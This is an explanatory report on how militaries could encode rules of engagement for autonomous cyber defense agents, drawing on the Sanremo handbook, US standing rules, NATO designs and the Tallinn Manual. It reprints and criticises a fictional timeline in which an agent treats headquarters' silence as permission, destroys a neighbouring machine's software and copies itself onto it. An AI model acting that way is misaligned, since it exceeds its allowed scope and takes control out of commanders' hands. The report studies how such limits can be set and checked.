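# Encoding rules of engagement for autonomous cyber defense agents

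## What cyber defense agents do and why they need rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that permit, limit or forbid uses of force and of specified capabilities. Armed forces have issued them to soldiers, pilots and ships' captains for decades, and a person has always interpreted them. An autonomous cyber defense agent is software that detects intrusions into a computer network and responds without a human directing each step. Militaries are now training such agents, largely because malware can spread faster than a chain of command can respond. Someone therefore has to decide which ROE an agent can apply by itself and how to put them in a form that software can execute.

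### Rules of engagement and the law behind them

Definitions of ROE differ in how much they cover. *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, reproduces the US joint doctrine definition, under which ROE govern when forces start or continue "combat engagement with other forces encountered." This wording suits a patrol or a warship better than a cyber agent, since software that deletes a file on a distant server has not encountered any forces in the ordinary sense. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model text for training and operations in any country, defines ROE more broadly, as authorizing or limiting the use of force, the positioning of forces and the employment of specific capabilities, among other things. This definition is more useful for cyber operations because it covers a tool for deleting files on somebody else's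 server, which is a capability.

"Touch nothing outside the network without the commander's approval" is a rule of engagement. ROE are separate from missions ("Keep the supply network running") and tactical instructions ("Restore from backup before reconnecting"). Some nations treat ROE as guidance and others as binding commands, but in every nation ROE may be stricter than the law and may never permit what it forbids. Real ROE are generally classified (the US standing rules are Secret), so public discussion has to work from unclassified models like the Sanremo one.

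Most of the law that matters here is the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law. Three of its duties bear directly on what an agent may do:

- Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- Proportionality in attack forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
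- Precautions are the duties to take constant care to spare civilians: to verify targets, choose less harmful means, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The word "proportionality" also has a second use, which Cole and colleagues warn readers not to confuse with the first. In self-defense, it means using no more force than it takes to end the attack or threat. Lawyers still argue over how these rules apply to computers, often citing the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding restatement by experts of how international law applies to cyber operations.

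### How an agent works

Autonomous cyber defense has no agreed definition. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studied the field with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, defines it simply as agents that do some of a human defender's work at the speed of digital attacks. A NATO research group that began work in 2016 went into much more detail. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) laid out a template of parts and connections that different nations could build to, so that their agents would work together.

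A cyber defense agent is meant to work on the computers of one vehicle, ship or drone when malware has got in, or probably has. The enemy is jamming communications, so a central team of analysts may never see the data it would need to help. The crew, if there is one, has neither the time nor the training to fight malware.

Suppose the vehicle is in combat and a routine check detects a change in a system file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The agent then goes through a loop.

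1. **Sensing.** The agent gathers readings from the computers it guards and compares them with patterns it has learned. The changed hash matches a pattern of trouble, and this sets off planning.
2. **Planning.** One function takes the current state and returns the actions available. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the state that would follow. Applied over and over, the two produce a tree of possible futures. With 10 actions available at each point and six steps of lookahead, the tree has a million endings, so the agent must prune it.
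3. **Acting.** The agent picks the plan whose predicted outcome best serves the mission's goals, weighing efficacy, speed and risk. In an emergency it takes one of the first plans on offer, in this case restoring the file from a backup. It then carries out the plan with an administrator's privileges and checks both that each step worked and what the step did to the rest of the system.
4. **Learning.** The results go back into the agent's store of knowledge and change how it reads and answers the next intrusion.

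A further function lets the agent consult other agents, a command node or a human, when a channel is open.

Rules of engagement (ROE) apply when the agent chooses a plan. Kott and colleagues require that the agent be able to delete or quarantine software on its own while observing the specified ROE, and they expect policies, in the form of rules or goals, to guide its choice. Their design includes little more than this for ROE, and none of the 14 components they list stores ROE or checks compliance with them.

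A fictional timeline that they reprint from a journal article illustrates some of what this leaves open. (The durations are only illustrative.) An agent called Blue-17 guards a small military device. Within a fraction of a second of starting up, it detects an enemy program and asks its command node for instructions, but gets no answer. At three seconds it asks two neighboring agents, and at ten it gives up on them. At twelve, because it has low confidence in the detection, it cuts the enemy program's communications and confines it to a honeypot, a decoy environment where the defender can watch it. At 23 seconds one neighbor replies with an invalid signature, and Blue-17 concludes that the neighbor is compromised. By 28 seconds it has quarantined or destroyed the neighbor's software, which it then replaces with a copy of itself.

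In this story, Blue-17 asks headquarters for confirmation before doing anything destructive, treats silence as permission, and goes ahead, though more mildly than it might have. It takes the destructive action on another computer, even though Kott and colleagues say earlier in the same document that an agent may take such actions only on the computer where it resides. In their chapter on execution they go further, and want the agent to be able to slow attackers down, trace them and, "under some circumstances, even attack," but they don't name the circumstances. It is reasonable for engineers to write the design and leave the orders to someone else, but they state the limit on destructive actions only in a sentence in the introduction, so it is easy to forget by the appendix.

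### Why the orders have to come first

Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks*, gave the standard reasons why the alternative, having a person approve each step, would not work in a major war: too many devices, too few soldiers, too fast a battle and too little working radio. In a large city, a brigade's computers would also be mixed in with everyone else's, at a density he thought might reach a million devices per square kilometer. At the time he judged that an agent able to cope with such a place was beyond the state of AI. By October 2026, US Army Cyber Command had agents working in the Army's own network under human oversight, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*.

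*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018), the report of the NATO group's 2017 workshop, had already addressed what an agent should do when it can't reach a human. It proposed that the agent try a series of methods in order until one yields an acceptable decision. The agent starts with patterns learned before deployment, then learns from the current situation, then asks a human, then searches through likely moves and countermoves. It skips asking a human if it has no channel to one or no time. If every method fails, it falls back on a preset behavior, which might be to do nothing, to act on weaker evidence than usual, or to shut itself down. No single fallback suits every mission, so someone has to load the right one before the agent is deployed.

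The basic case for giving agents ROE is that a commander who cannot give an order at the moment of decision has to give it beforehand. Other safeguards help, but they serve different purposes. CSET wants operators to be able to redirect or terminate an agent, and wants logs that people can later use to establish that its actions were lawful and proportionate. But termination needs a working connection, and people read logs after the damage is done. Designers can also restrict what an agent can reach, which the workshop participants thought should be the first design decision. They added that an agent restricted too tightly may fail at its mission.

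### From mild actions to intrusive ones

The NATO documents and the computer scientist Tanel Tammet, in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), list many possible actions. The list below orders them roughly by how much they take away from somebody.

| Action | Examples | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Scan logs, check files for changes, raise an alert | An analyst's time |
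| Deceive | Plant a fake password file, open a fake service, move a service to another port | Confusion among legitimate users |
| Restrict | Lock configurations, limit traffic by direction or volume, block an outside address | Innocent users lose access |
| Isolate | Quarantine a file, isolate a process, disconnect a computer | The unit loses a working function |
| Remove and rebuild | Delete software, shut down a computer, restore the last good state | Lost data or a broken computer |
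| Act on outside systems | Alter or copy an adversary's data; degrade, disrupt or destroy its systems | Harm to third parties, possibly in another country |

NATO's doctrine *Cyberspace Operations* defines the verbs in the bottom row. Degrading a system means cutting its performance to a chosen level, disrupting it means denying its use completely for a set time, and destroying it means denying its use irreparably.

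The order is only rough, because context can turn a mild action into a serious one. Banks and other civilian organizations already let software block suspicious outside addresses, and Tammet notes that it sometimes blocks well-meaning ones. He considers mistaken shutdowns inevitable when military agents isolate breached systems, and he advises planning for people to override them. The NATO workshop gave a worse example, in which each of a set of network gateways has learned to slow down when one source suddenly sends a lot of traffic. Each response is sensible by itself, but in an emergency all the gateways slow down together, just when everyone needs them. So even an agent that never leaves its own network needs rules about what it may switch off.

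### Inside and outside the network

Acting on outside systems differs in kind from everything above it in the table. *JP 3-12* (2018), the US military's joint doctrine for cyberspace operations, distinguishes internal defensive measures, which take place within the defended network, from response actions, which take place outside it "without the permission of the owner of the affected system."

Internal measures and response actions need very different authority. On the US Defense Department's own networks, a standing order already covers internal measures such as rerouting traffic, isolating computers and restoring them, and most defensive missions are of this kind. A response action requires a properly coordinated military order and careful consideration of its scope, rules of engagement and objectives. It normally happens in foreign cyberspace and may rise to a use of force, with physical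 damage to enemy systems, depending on factors such as whether open hostilities exist or are imminent and how certain the defender is about who is responsible.

NATO draws a similar line around its own networks and those it has authorized access to. Any effect beyond them, even for a defensive purpose, must come from a member state that volunteers it through a separate mechanism.

Most of the legal difficulty begins at this line. Inside it, the defender owns the machines or has the owner's consent, and if the agent breaks one, the loss falls mainly on the defender's own side. A machine outside it belongs to somebody else, often in a state with its own rights over what happens on its territory. The defender also has to know who is behind the attack. *JP 3-12* treats attribution as crucial for any external action beyond authorized self-defense, and says that the design of the internet makes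 it hard. Military and civilian systems are also so entangled that acting on one router can cause collateral effects (unintended effects on civilians and civilian systems) far from the target.

One weakness of the line is that it depends on where the action takes place, while the harm may occur elsewhere. A block that a defender sets on its own firewall is an internal measure even when it keeps out civilians who badly need to get through.

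### The supply network case

The following case is constructed. It describes no real incident, and the numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

In an armed conflict, an agent guards the 400 computers that manage a brigade's supplies. Malware has infected 40 of them and is spreading to 10 more each minute. At this rate, it will infect all 400 in 36 minutes. The attacker sends commands from a rented virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others like it. The server is in a neutral state, and 60 other customers use it. The commands reach the brigade through a hospital's router, so they look like traffic from the hospital.

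The agent can take any of four actions:

- **A.** Isolate its own infected computers.
- **B.** Block all traffic from the hospital.
- **C.** Delete the attacker's tools on the rented machine.
- **D.** Shut down the shared server.

A and B are internal defensive measures. The agent carries out both on the brigade's own equipment, although B also stops every legitimate message the hospital sends to the brigade. C and D are response actions on a machine in a country that is not in the war. C targets only the attacker's files, while D takes 60 other customers offline along with the attacker.

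Human approval takes 20 minutes. In that time the infection spreads to 200 more computers, and the remaining 160 would be infected within another 16 minutes. Waiting makes even the mildest option, isolating the infected computers, more disruptive, because the brigade would have to do without 240 computers instead of 40.

Which of A to D may the agent take alone?

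## How rules of engagement are drafted, interpreted and delegated

A human defender choosing among the same four options would consult the ROE for the operation. A headquarters staff would have written them weeks earlier, without knowing about the hospital's router or the rented machine. Armed forces have an established way of writing rules for events they can't foresee, and it leaves much to the reader's judgment.

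### Law, policy and the mission

Rules of engagement depend on the law, government policy and the needs of the mission. The law limits what a force may do, policy usually limits it further, and the mission determines which permissions the force needs.

The relevant law includes more than the law of armed conflict. National laws differ, for instance, on whether soldiers may use force to protect property. Still more law applies to cyber operations. In a speech, the Department of Defense's general counsel evaluated them against the international ban on intervening in another state's affairs and the rules on countermeasures (normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach). He also considered the US Constitution's protection of free speech (First Amendment) and ban on unreasonable searches (Fourth Amendment).

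Policy can be much stricter than the law. Cole and colleagues give the example of a commander who forbids every attack with foreseeable collateral damage, although the law forbids only excessive damage. Another commander might order a force to disable certain targets even though it could lawfully destroy them.

Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than the law but not more permissive, because a government can give up freedoms the law leaves it but can't give its soldiers a freedom it doesn't have. The law of armed conflict also binds soldiers individually, so an order that ignored it would not make their acts lawful. Each commander may likewise tighten the rules that come from above but may not loosen them. Reis (2024), in *How International (Humanitarian) Law Influences the Rules of Engagement*, a master's thesis on NATO and European Union practice, writes that allies follow the same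 principle when a member state attaches its own restrictions, called caveats, to an operation's ROE, since these may not be more permissive than the original.

Reis also points out that in peacetime a force needs ROE to authorize any use of force beyond self-defense, whereas in an armed conflict the law already lets it fight the enemy and ROE mainly restrict it. The supply network case falls between the two, because the brigade is at war but the server is in a country that isn't.

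The mission favors option C, deleting the attacker's tools on the rented machine, because it would cut off the attacker's commands. Whether the law allows it depends partly on what a state may do to a computer in neutral territory. Policy might rule it out even if the law did not. For example, the government may be negotiating with the neutral state over a supply route and want nobody to touch a server there. An agent could not infer that restriction from network traffic, however good its sensors were, so somebody has to put it in the rules.

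### The Sanremo method

Cole and colleagues wrote a menu from which a staff selects rules. Each numbered series covers one kind of activity and offers lettered options, usually ranging from a ban to a broad permission. In Series 23, on warning shots, 23 A forbids them, 23 B permits them near whatever the staff specifies, 23 C permits them to make someone comply with an instruction, and 23 D permits them without either condition. Many options contradict each other because nations disagree and each will choose its own. Spare letters and numbers leave room for rules the menu lacks.

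To draft a set of ROE, the staff goes through these steps:

1. Analyze the mission and decide whether it is part of an armed conflict, and of what kind, since this determines which law applies.
2. List the tasks that the force has to carry out and find any rules already in force.
3. Choose the compulsory rules. Every set needs a rule on individual self-defense, unit self-defense, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the rule is a ban. A mission beyond self-defense also needs a rule from Series 20, on force to accomplish the mission. In an armed conflict the staff adds rules on military objectives and on neutrals.
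4. Add rules that suit the environment and the task. For cyberspace, the handbook suggests Series 131, on computer network operations, and two series on satellites.
5. Look through the rest of the menu, write new rules under spare numbers where necessary, and decide which rules a higher commander will retain.
6. Compare the draft with the list of tasks, fix any gaps and send it up for approval.

Many of the rules contain the word SPECIFY, which marks a blank. Rule 50 B, for example, forbids a force to come within a certain distance of a certain area, and the staff must supply both. Blanks let many operations use the same rule, but a force cannot apply the rule until somebody fills them in.

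The handbook takes what it calls a restrictive approach. If the ROE do not mention a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to take it, except in self-defense. Allow lists in computer security apply the same idea by refusing anything not expressly permitted. This default is cautious, but it requires the staff to anticipate everything the force will need.

A retained rule is on a force's list of rules, but the force may use it only with the specific approval of a named commander. In the handbook's sample order for a naval force enforcing sanctions, the commander of the operation retains the rule that permits disabling fire, which is fire meant to stop a ship without sinking it. The commander of the whole multinational force, one level higher, retains the rule on boarding a ship without its master's agreement.

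The commander may give approval for a period, an area or an entire mission instead of case by case, using the quickest appropriate means and confirming it formally afterward. This is useful for cyber defense, where a commander might release a retained rule for only the next six hours or only one part of a network.

Commanders and higher headquarters use three kinds of message to update the rules. A commander who needs a new rule sends a request, which must explain why the force needs it and what will happen without it. Higher headquarters replies with an authorization message, which can grant or refuse the request. The commander then sends an implementation message to the force, and may add restrictions or withhold some of what headquarters granted. Every message repeats the full list of rules in force so that nobody has to reconstruct it from earlier messages.

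In the handbook's example, warships from a country called Bravo are harassing the sanctions force, and smugglers are operating in Bravo's territorial sea. The commander requests two rules, one permitting force against anyone who interferes with the mission and one permitting entry into Bravo's territorial sea. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy. The commander may well not have known this.

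The US Naval War College, whose professor Dennis Mandsager started the Sanremo project, published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* in 2022. Like the Sanremo handbook, it is a guide for training, exercises, war games and real operations.

### Series 131 and the supply network

Series 131 has only four rules. The table paraphrases them.

| Rule | What it does | What the staff must fill in |
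|---|---|---|
| 131 A | Forbids computer network attacks | Nothing |
| 131 B | Permits computer network attacks | Who authorizes them, the effect, the target systems, and whose systems they are |
| 131 C | Permits active computer network defense in response to unauthorized activity within friendly systems | Who authorizes it |
| 131 D | Permits computer network exploitation, which means gathering data from an adversary's systems | Who authorizes it and the target |

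Cole and colleagues define a computer network attack as using networks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information, or the computers and networks themselves. Deleting a single file on someone else's machine is enough. Option C is therefore a computer network attack and needs rule 131 B. This definition is much broader than that of "attack" in the law of armed conflict, so an operation can be a computer network attack without being an attack under that law.

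The handbook does not say who should fill in each blank. It leaves the drafting to operations or planning staff, with a legal adviser as their main assistant, and recommends a planning cell that also has policy advisers and cyberspace specialists. For 131 B, they could divide the work like this:

- **Who authorizes it.** The national authority that approves the ROE decides how far down to delegate, and chooses the joint force commander.
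- **The effect.** The operations staff ask for "delete." They don't ask for "destroy," because the mission doesn't require wrecking anybody's hardware.
- **The target systems.** The cyberspace specialists would like to name a particular machine, but weeks before the intrusion there is no machine to name. They write "software that controls malware found on friendly networks."
- **Whose systems.** The policy advisers write "the armed forces of the enemy state," and the legal adviser checks the result.

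The finished rule lets the joint force commander approve option C. It does not authorize option D, because a server shared with 60 other customers is neither control software nor the enemy's. But the staff could only fill the third blank with a description, so somebody must still judge, during the attack, whether the files on the rented machine fit it. The fourth blank is a bigger problem, because nobody knows whether the rule applies until someone establishes that the enemy's armed forces are behind commands that seem to come from a hospital.

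Rule 131 C covers a response to unauthorized activity *within* friendly systems but doesn't specify where the response may take place. One officer might read it as permission to isolate the brigade's own computers. Another might read it as permission to act against the rented machine, since the malware that prompted the response is within a friendly system. The glossary doesn't resolve this, because it defines computer network defense but not "active" computer network defense. *JP 3-12*, the US doctrine, avoids the ambiguity by separating internal defensive measures from response actions.

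A careful staff could use the spare letters to write 131 E, permitting the isolation of infected computers on the supply network, and 131 F, permitting the blocking of traffic from a medical facility, with authority for 131 F retained by the brigade commander. In an armed conflict, it would also have to choose a rule on neutrals. If it chose 32 A, which forbids interfering with the activities of neutrals, it might take back a power that 131 B gives the joint force commander, because deleting an enemy's files from a neutral company's server may interfere with the company's activities. Under the handbook, that question would go to higher headquarters.

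Under these rules, the agent could take option A alone, would need the brigade commander for B and the joint force commander (and probably a lawyer) for C, and would have no authority for D. Another staff could lawfully write stricter rules. Each of these answers depends on a decision that people made in advance, and two of those decisions, on neutrals and on the meaning of "active," are easy to overlook until something goes wrong.

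### The US standing rules

The United States has its own standing rules of engagement, which apply to its forces abroad at all times and to air and maritime defense of the homeland. The Department of Defense (2023) released the 2005 version, with large parts blacked out, in response to a freedom-of-information request. The basic instruction and the general policy on self-defense are unclassified. Most of the redactions are in the enclosures on particular kinds of operation and in the list of specific measures.

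These rules have the opposite default to Sanremo's. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission, unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces in a region, or of a function such as transport). The same document contains separate rules for forces that support civil authorities or guard bases at home. Those forces need the Secretary's approval to use any weapon or tactic that their rules don't approve.

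The default matters more for an agent than for a soldier. A soldier who does something the rules never mentioned has usually picked from a short list of familiar actions. An agent that searches through millions of possible plans may well find one that nobody on the staff imagined. A restrictive default would forbid that plan, while a permissive one would allow it unless there were some other reason against it.

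The US rules also separate self-defense from mission accomplishment. Unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but they may limit how individual members of the unit defend themselves. Higher authority can shape the use of force to accomplish a mission through supplemental measures. Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may engage it without waiting for it to do anything threatening.

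The number of a supplemental measure shows who controls it.

| Measures | Who may approve them |
|---|---|
| 001–099 | The Secretary of Defense |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the power |
| 200–699 | Subordinate commanders, unless someone above them withholds it |

In one sample message, a task force worried about crime near its base asks to use riot control agents, "to include cayenne pepper spray." This is measure 110, so the request goes to the combatant commander. The example gives some idea of how closely headquarters can control a capability it considers sensitive, even pepper spray.

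A commander at any level may tighten rules that the Secretary has approved, but must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. The document doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that tighter rules can cause a force to fail at its mission, and the people who set the mission ought to know about that risk.

The enclosure on information operations, which include computer network operations, is among the most heavily redacted, but a few cyber provisions are still readable. The Secretary must authorize the use of email or web pages for psychological operations and any tactical deception that involves intruding on information systems. One fragment, on an otherwise blank page, lists actions to find the source of a hostile act alongside actions that adversely affect "intermediary and adversary systems," provided they do so "temporarily and minimally using generally accepted protocols."

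An intermediary system is one that an attack passes through, such as a hospital's router. As early as 2005, US rules covered possible interference with such systems, but only if it was mild and brief. The text that would show who could approve it is missing. The list of measures under subordinate commanders' control also has a heading for information operations, but nothing below it is legible.

### Why cyber rules are harder to write

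Efforts to write cyber ROE date back to at least 2002, when O'Donnell and Kraska's *International Law of Armed Conflict and Computer Network Attack* offered commanders a framework for starting to develop rules for computer network attack, both in war and outside it. In 2011, General Keith Alexander, head of US Cyber Command, told reporters that the Joint Staff was still reviewing doctrine on the subject (*Doctrine to Establish Rules of Engagement Against Cyber Attacks*, 2011).

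In *Rules of Engagement for Cyberspace Operations*, Kehler, Lin and Sulmeyer (2017) write that the US military has decades of experience writing rules of engagement for kinetic weapons, which do damage by physical force, but that several characteristics of cyberspace make rules for cyber weapons more complicated to write. Sensitive questions of command and control, and of escalation, also affect what the rules can contain.

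The Sanremo menu notes that computer operations often involve no physical force, which makes it hard to tell when one amounts to a hostile act. It sensibly suggests considering severity, immediacy, directness and effects, but these are much harder to observe than a missile boat closing to firing range. Series 31, on identifying targets, lists about a dozen means, including sight, thermal imaging, flight path and magnetic signature. Most of them can't help identify who rented a virtual machine. Many other rules rely on distance, which doesn't help in the supply network case, where the attacker is effectively no farther from the brigade's computers than the hospital is.

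The opposing view is that armed forces already have the controls they need and only have to adapt them. Kehler, Lin and Sulmeyer themselves say the US military wants to bring cyber weapons under a common framework of principles for all weapons. Nextgov's *What does international law mean for cyber warfare?* (2013) reported that the Pentagon was modeling its cyber rules on existing ROE. The Sanremo menu includes Series 131 alongside warning shots and naval mines, with the same blanks and message formats.

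This view is right about who decides, since retained rules, blanks for the approving authority and the three kinds of message carry over to cyber operations almost unchanged. They deal with commanders, who are the same people in every domain. The view is weaker on what those commanders decide about. A ship's captain can apply "no closer than two miles" with a radar, but nobody has an equally good unit for how close a program has come to a hospital's patient records. The staff has to describe effects instead, and effects are harder to predict and check.

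### Who may approve a US cyber operation

The authority to approve US operations outside the military's own networks has changed hands several times, mostly in secret. Under the 2005 standing rules, the Secretary of Defense kept the authority to approve at least some intrusions. By 2013, a cyber action against an adversary needed approval from the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military affairs. After three years of argument, the Pentagon was then close to adopting new standing rules that would let commanders respond to a direct cyberattack with offensive measures without seeking White House approval.

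A directive that President Obama signed in 2012, which leaked in 2013, required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum is classified, but officials have said that it allows the president to delegate defined authorities for time-sensitive military cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, which requires a coordinated military order for every response action, is consistent with this arrangement.

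Some people think the delegation has not gone far enough. DefenseScoop's *NSPM-13* quotes Don Bacon, a member of Congress, who believes that "our own rules of engagement are holding us back" in cyberspace. His complaint is about speed, and it is partly fair. But the long argument was over whether a cabinet secretary or a senior commander could be trusted with decisions that had belonged to the White House. Delegating a response action to software would go several steps further at once.

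ROE can differ between nations in a multinational force, and Cole and colleagues provide a table for recording what each nation's ROE allow. In their example, nation D may board ships that resist, though "only if low threat of resistance," while nations A, B and C may not board at all. Reis finds no standard cyber ROE within NATO, only a lowest common denominator. Two agents built to the NATO research group's common template and guarding the same network might therefore have to respond differently to the same attack, because each would be loaded with its own nation's caveats. Each would also need information about what it could request from the other.

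### How people interpret the rules

ROE are usually much shorter by the time they reach the people who apply them. Soldiers often get a pocket-sized card. The Sanremo card for armed conflict tells them to fire only aimed shots, use no more force than they need to neutralize a threat, and minimize harm to civilians. On the back is a code of conduct with instructions such as "Respect civilians and their property." Cole and colleagues warn that a card is no substitute for training. A recruit who had never heard of the law of armed conflict would learn very little from that instruction alone.

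Training supplies most of what the card leaves out. The handbook recommends working through scenarios the force is likely to meet, such as a car that won't stop at a checkpoint. Soldiers learn what "necessary" means by seeing several cases and being corrected when they get one wrong. Commanders in a multinational force should also meet to make sure they understand the rules the same way. Reis holds the commander responsible for making sure subordinates understand the ROE before a decisive moment exposes any doubts.

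Lawyers help at every stage. In the US system, the operations directorate develops the ROE during a crisis, and the staff judge advocate, the command's senior military lawyer, helps fit them into the plan. The Sanremo handbook also has a ten-question checklist for deciding whether to permit a planned attack. Some questions are factual, such as whether the target is on a no-strike list, while others require judgment, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Even when the answers permit the attack, the checklist requires the user to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change.

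Cyber exercises use "rules of engagement" more loosely, to mean rules for the players' conduct, but they also require participants to understand those rules. The NSA's *CDX Gray Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) governed a team that simulated ordinary users in a cyber defense exercise. Every member had to sign a statement that they had read and understood the rules. The signature matters because the organizers can hold a person to it. The team leader also had to approve each action before anyone tried it.

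Cole and colleagues say that commanders who are uncertain about the ROE must immediately seek clarification or a change. The US standing rules also acknowledge the limits of drafting, stating that ROE "can never substitute for [commanders'] sound judgment."

Two slips in the Sanremo handbook's sample messages about Bravo's warships show how much interpretation readers supply without noticing. The commander requests rule 20 D, which permits force against anyone who interferes with the mission. The opening paragraph of the reply authorizes 20 C, but the reply's list of new rules has 20 D, and 20 C was already in force. Any officer would conclude in a few seconds that somebody typed the wrong letter. The next message implements the rules, but its subject line labels it an authorization, and the officer would have little trouble with that either.

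A program that took each line literally would have more trouble. It would find that the message granted a rule it already had and included another that the opening paragraph didn't mention. It might reject the message as inconsistent, or accept one line and ignore the other. The officer avoids this by knowing what the commander was trying to do. That knowledge comes from shared training and from the common-sense assumption that a headquarters does not deliberately grant what it granted last week.

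Officers also use common sense to fill gaps in the rules. If an officer had permission to block traffic from a medical facility and learned that the facility was using the link to arrange an evacuation of wounded soldiers, the officer would hesitate, regardless of how rule 131 F was worded. Most ROE don't spell out such exceptions, because their drafters can rely on readers to recognize them.

Finally, the system relies on having someone to ask. A ship's captain who doubts whether a rule covers Bravo's waters can usually hold the ship outside them until headquarters replies, but in the supply network case the malware keeps spreading until the reply comes. The staff can avoid some of the delay by releasing retained rules in advance, but it must then guess which questions the agent would have asked.

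## When a defender may act outside its own network

Suppose the joint force commander has released rule 131 B for the next six hours. The agent has its own side's permission to delete the attacker's tools from the rented machine (option C). But one government's orders cannot waive the rights of the neutral state where the machine is located. Armed forces usually look for a legal basis in self-defense, which a hostile act or hostile intent can trigger.

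### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent one. Hostile intent consists of capability and intention, and a force may respond to it when the force reasonably believes, from everything it knows at the time, that an attack is imminent. Their handbook lists seven indicators of hostile intent, but they caution that no checklist can settle whether it exists. Six of the indicators appear below, each with the closest equivalent an agent might observe on a network. These network equivalents do not come from the handbook.

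| Sanremo indicator | Closest counterpart on a network | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming a weapon | Sending code that exploits a known flaw | Criminals, spies, hired security testers |
| Illuminating a target with radar | Scanning for open services | Researchers, curious amateurs |
| Closing within weapon range | Implanting code with an administrator's privileges | Spies, who need the same access to read files |
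| Passing targeting information | Sending a map of the network to an outside server | Spies, or thieves deciding what to steal |
| Laying mines | Leaving dormant code that a later signal will activate | Spies keeping a way back in |
| Ignoring queries and warnings | None, unless the intruder can receive a message | |

An agent can observe evidence for nearly every indicator, but the same evidence could point to a spy, a thief or an army. There are few innocent reasons to lock a fire-control radar onto a warship, but some people scan other people's networks as legitimate work. Encryption in progress is closer to a hostile act because it is already doing damage. But an enemy who wants to stop the brigade's deliveries and a criminal who wants money may run identical programs, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart until a ransom note appears.

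States generally don't treat peacetime cyber espionage as unlawful in itself, though damage done in the course of it can be, according to Schmitt (2020) in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*. An agent that mistakes a spy's implant for an attack and wrecks the spy's computers in response may therefore commit the first breach of international law in the exchange.

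The handbook also suggests ways to test intent, such as asking, warning, putting up a barrier, or changing course to see whether the other vessel follows. An agent can do some of this inside its own network. It can block a port or move a service, and if the intruder follows, that would at least rule out a stray scan. A decoy might reveal more. An intruder who copies a fake delivery schedule is probably after information, while one who deletes it probably wants to disrupt deliveries. Neither result would identify the intruder's employer, and a patient enemy might copy the schedule first and delete it later.

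### Whose self-defense

The handbook distinguishes personal, unit and national self-defense. Commanders may defend their own unit and other units from their nation. National self-defense is the state's right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to defend itself against an armed attack, and governments keep the decision to invoke it at the highest level. So a patrol that comes under fire can shoot back at once, without anyone having to decide whether the country has suffered an armed attack.

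The unit's right of self-defense is a weak basis for option C, even if the agent is treated as part of the unit. The rented machine is in a country that has attacked nobody, and governments reserve decisions such as using force there for themselves. A lawyer could describe option C as pursuit to that machine, since the handbook says self-defense includes pursuing forces that continue to show hostile intent, but ROE may limit how far a force can pursue.

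Even a unit with a clear right of self-defense may use force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. In the supply network case, the agent can isolate its infected computers (option A), so anyone who wants to go further must first explain why isolation would not protect the brigade.

Option D, shutting down the whole server, shows why it helps to distinguish the two kinds of proportionality. Deleting the attacker's tools would stop the commands, so shutting down the server uses more force than necessary and fails proportionality in self-defense. Proportionality in attack depends instead on how the harm to the 60 other customers compares with the military advantage. If all 60 had abandoned their accounts years ago, D might satisfy proportionality in attack but would still be excessive as self-defense.

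### Three legal grounds for a response

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Schmitt, sets out 154 rules with commentary. Jensen (2018), one of the experts involved, explains in the article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that every expert had to agree to the wording of each rule. Disagreements went into the commentary, where "a few of the Experts" normally means one or two people. The rules are therefore the safest part to rely on, but much of what an agent would need to know is in the commentary.

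The manual recognizes three main grounds on which a state may respond to a hostile cyber operation in ways that would otherwise be unlawful: self-defense, countermeasures and necessity.

Self-defense (Rules 71 to 75) requires an armed attack, which is a different threshold from an "attack" in the law of armed conflict. The experts took their test, "scale and effects," from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. An operation that injures people or causes significant physical damage qualifies, while theft, spying and brief interruptions of nonessential services do not. States disagree about the cases in between. France would include considerable economic damage, and the United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, calls the US position relatively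 isolated. He concedes that the scale-and-effects test is correct as law but "of little practical use."

The armed attack must also be under way or imminent. Most of the manual's discussion of imminence concerns the "last feasible window of opportunity," the point after which a state that waited could no longer defend itself effectively. Most of the experts would allow self-defense against a group that works for no state, but the International Court of Justice and France have taken a narrower view.

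Countermeasures (Rules 20 to 25) have a lower threshold. A countermeasure may aim only to make another state stop breaking international law or repair the harm, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible. Most of the experts also ruled out the use of force. The response doesn't have to target the computers behind the original operation, so a state could lawfully put pressure on the responsible government elsewhere.

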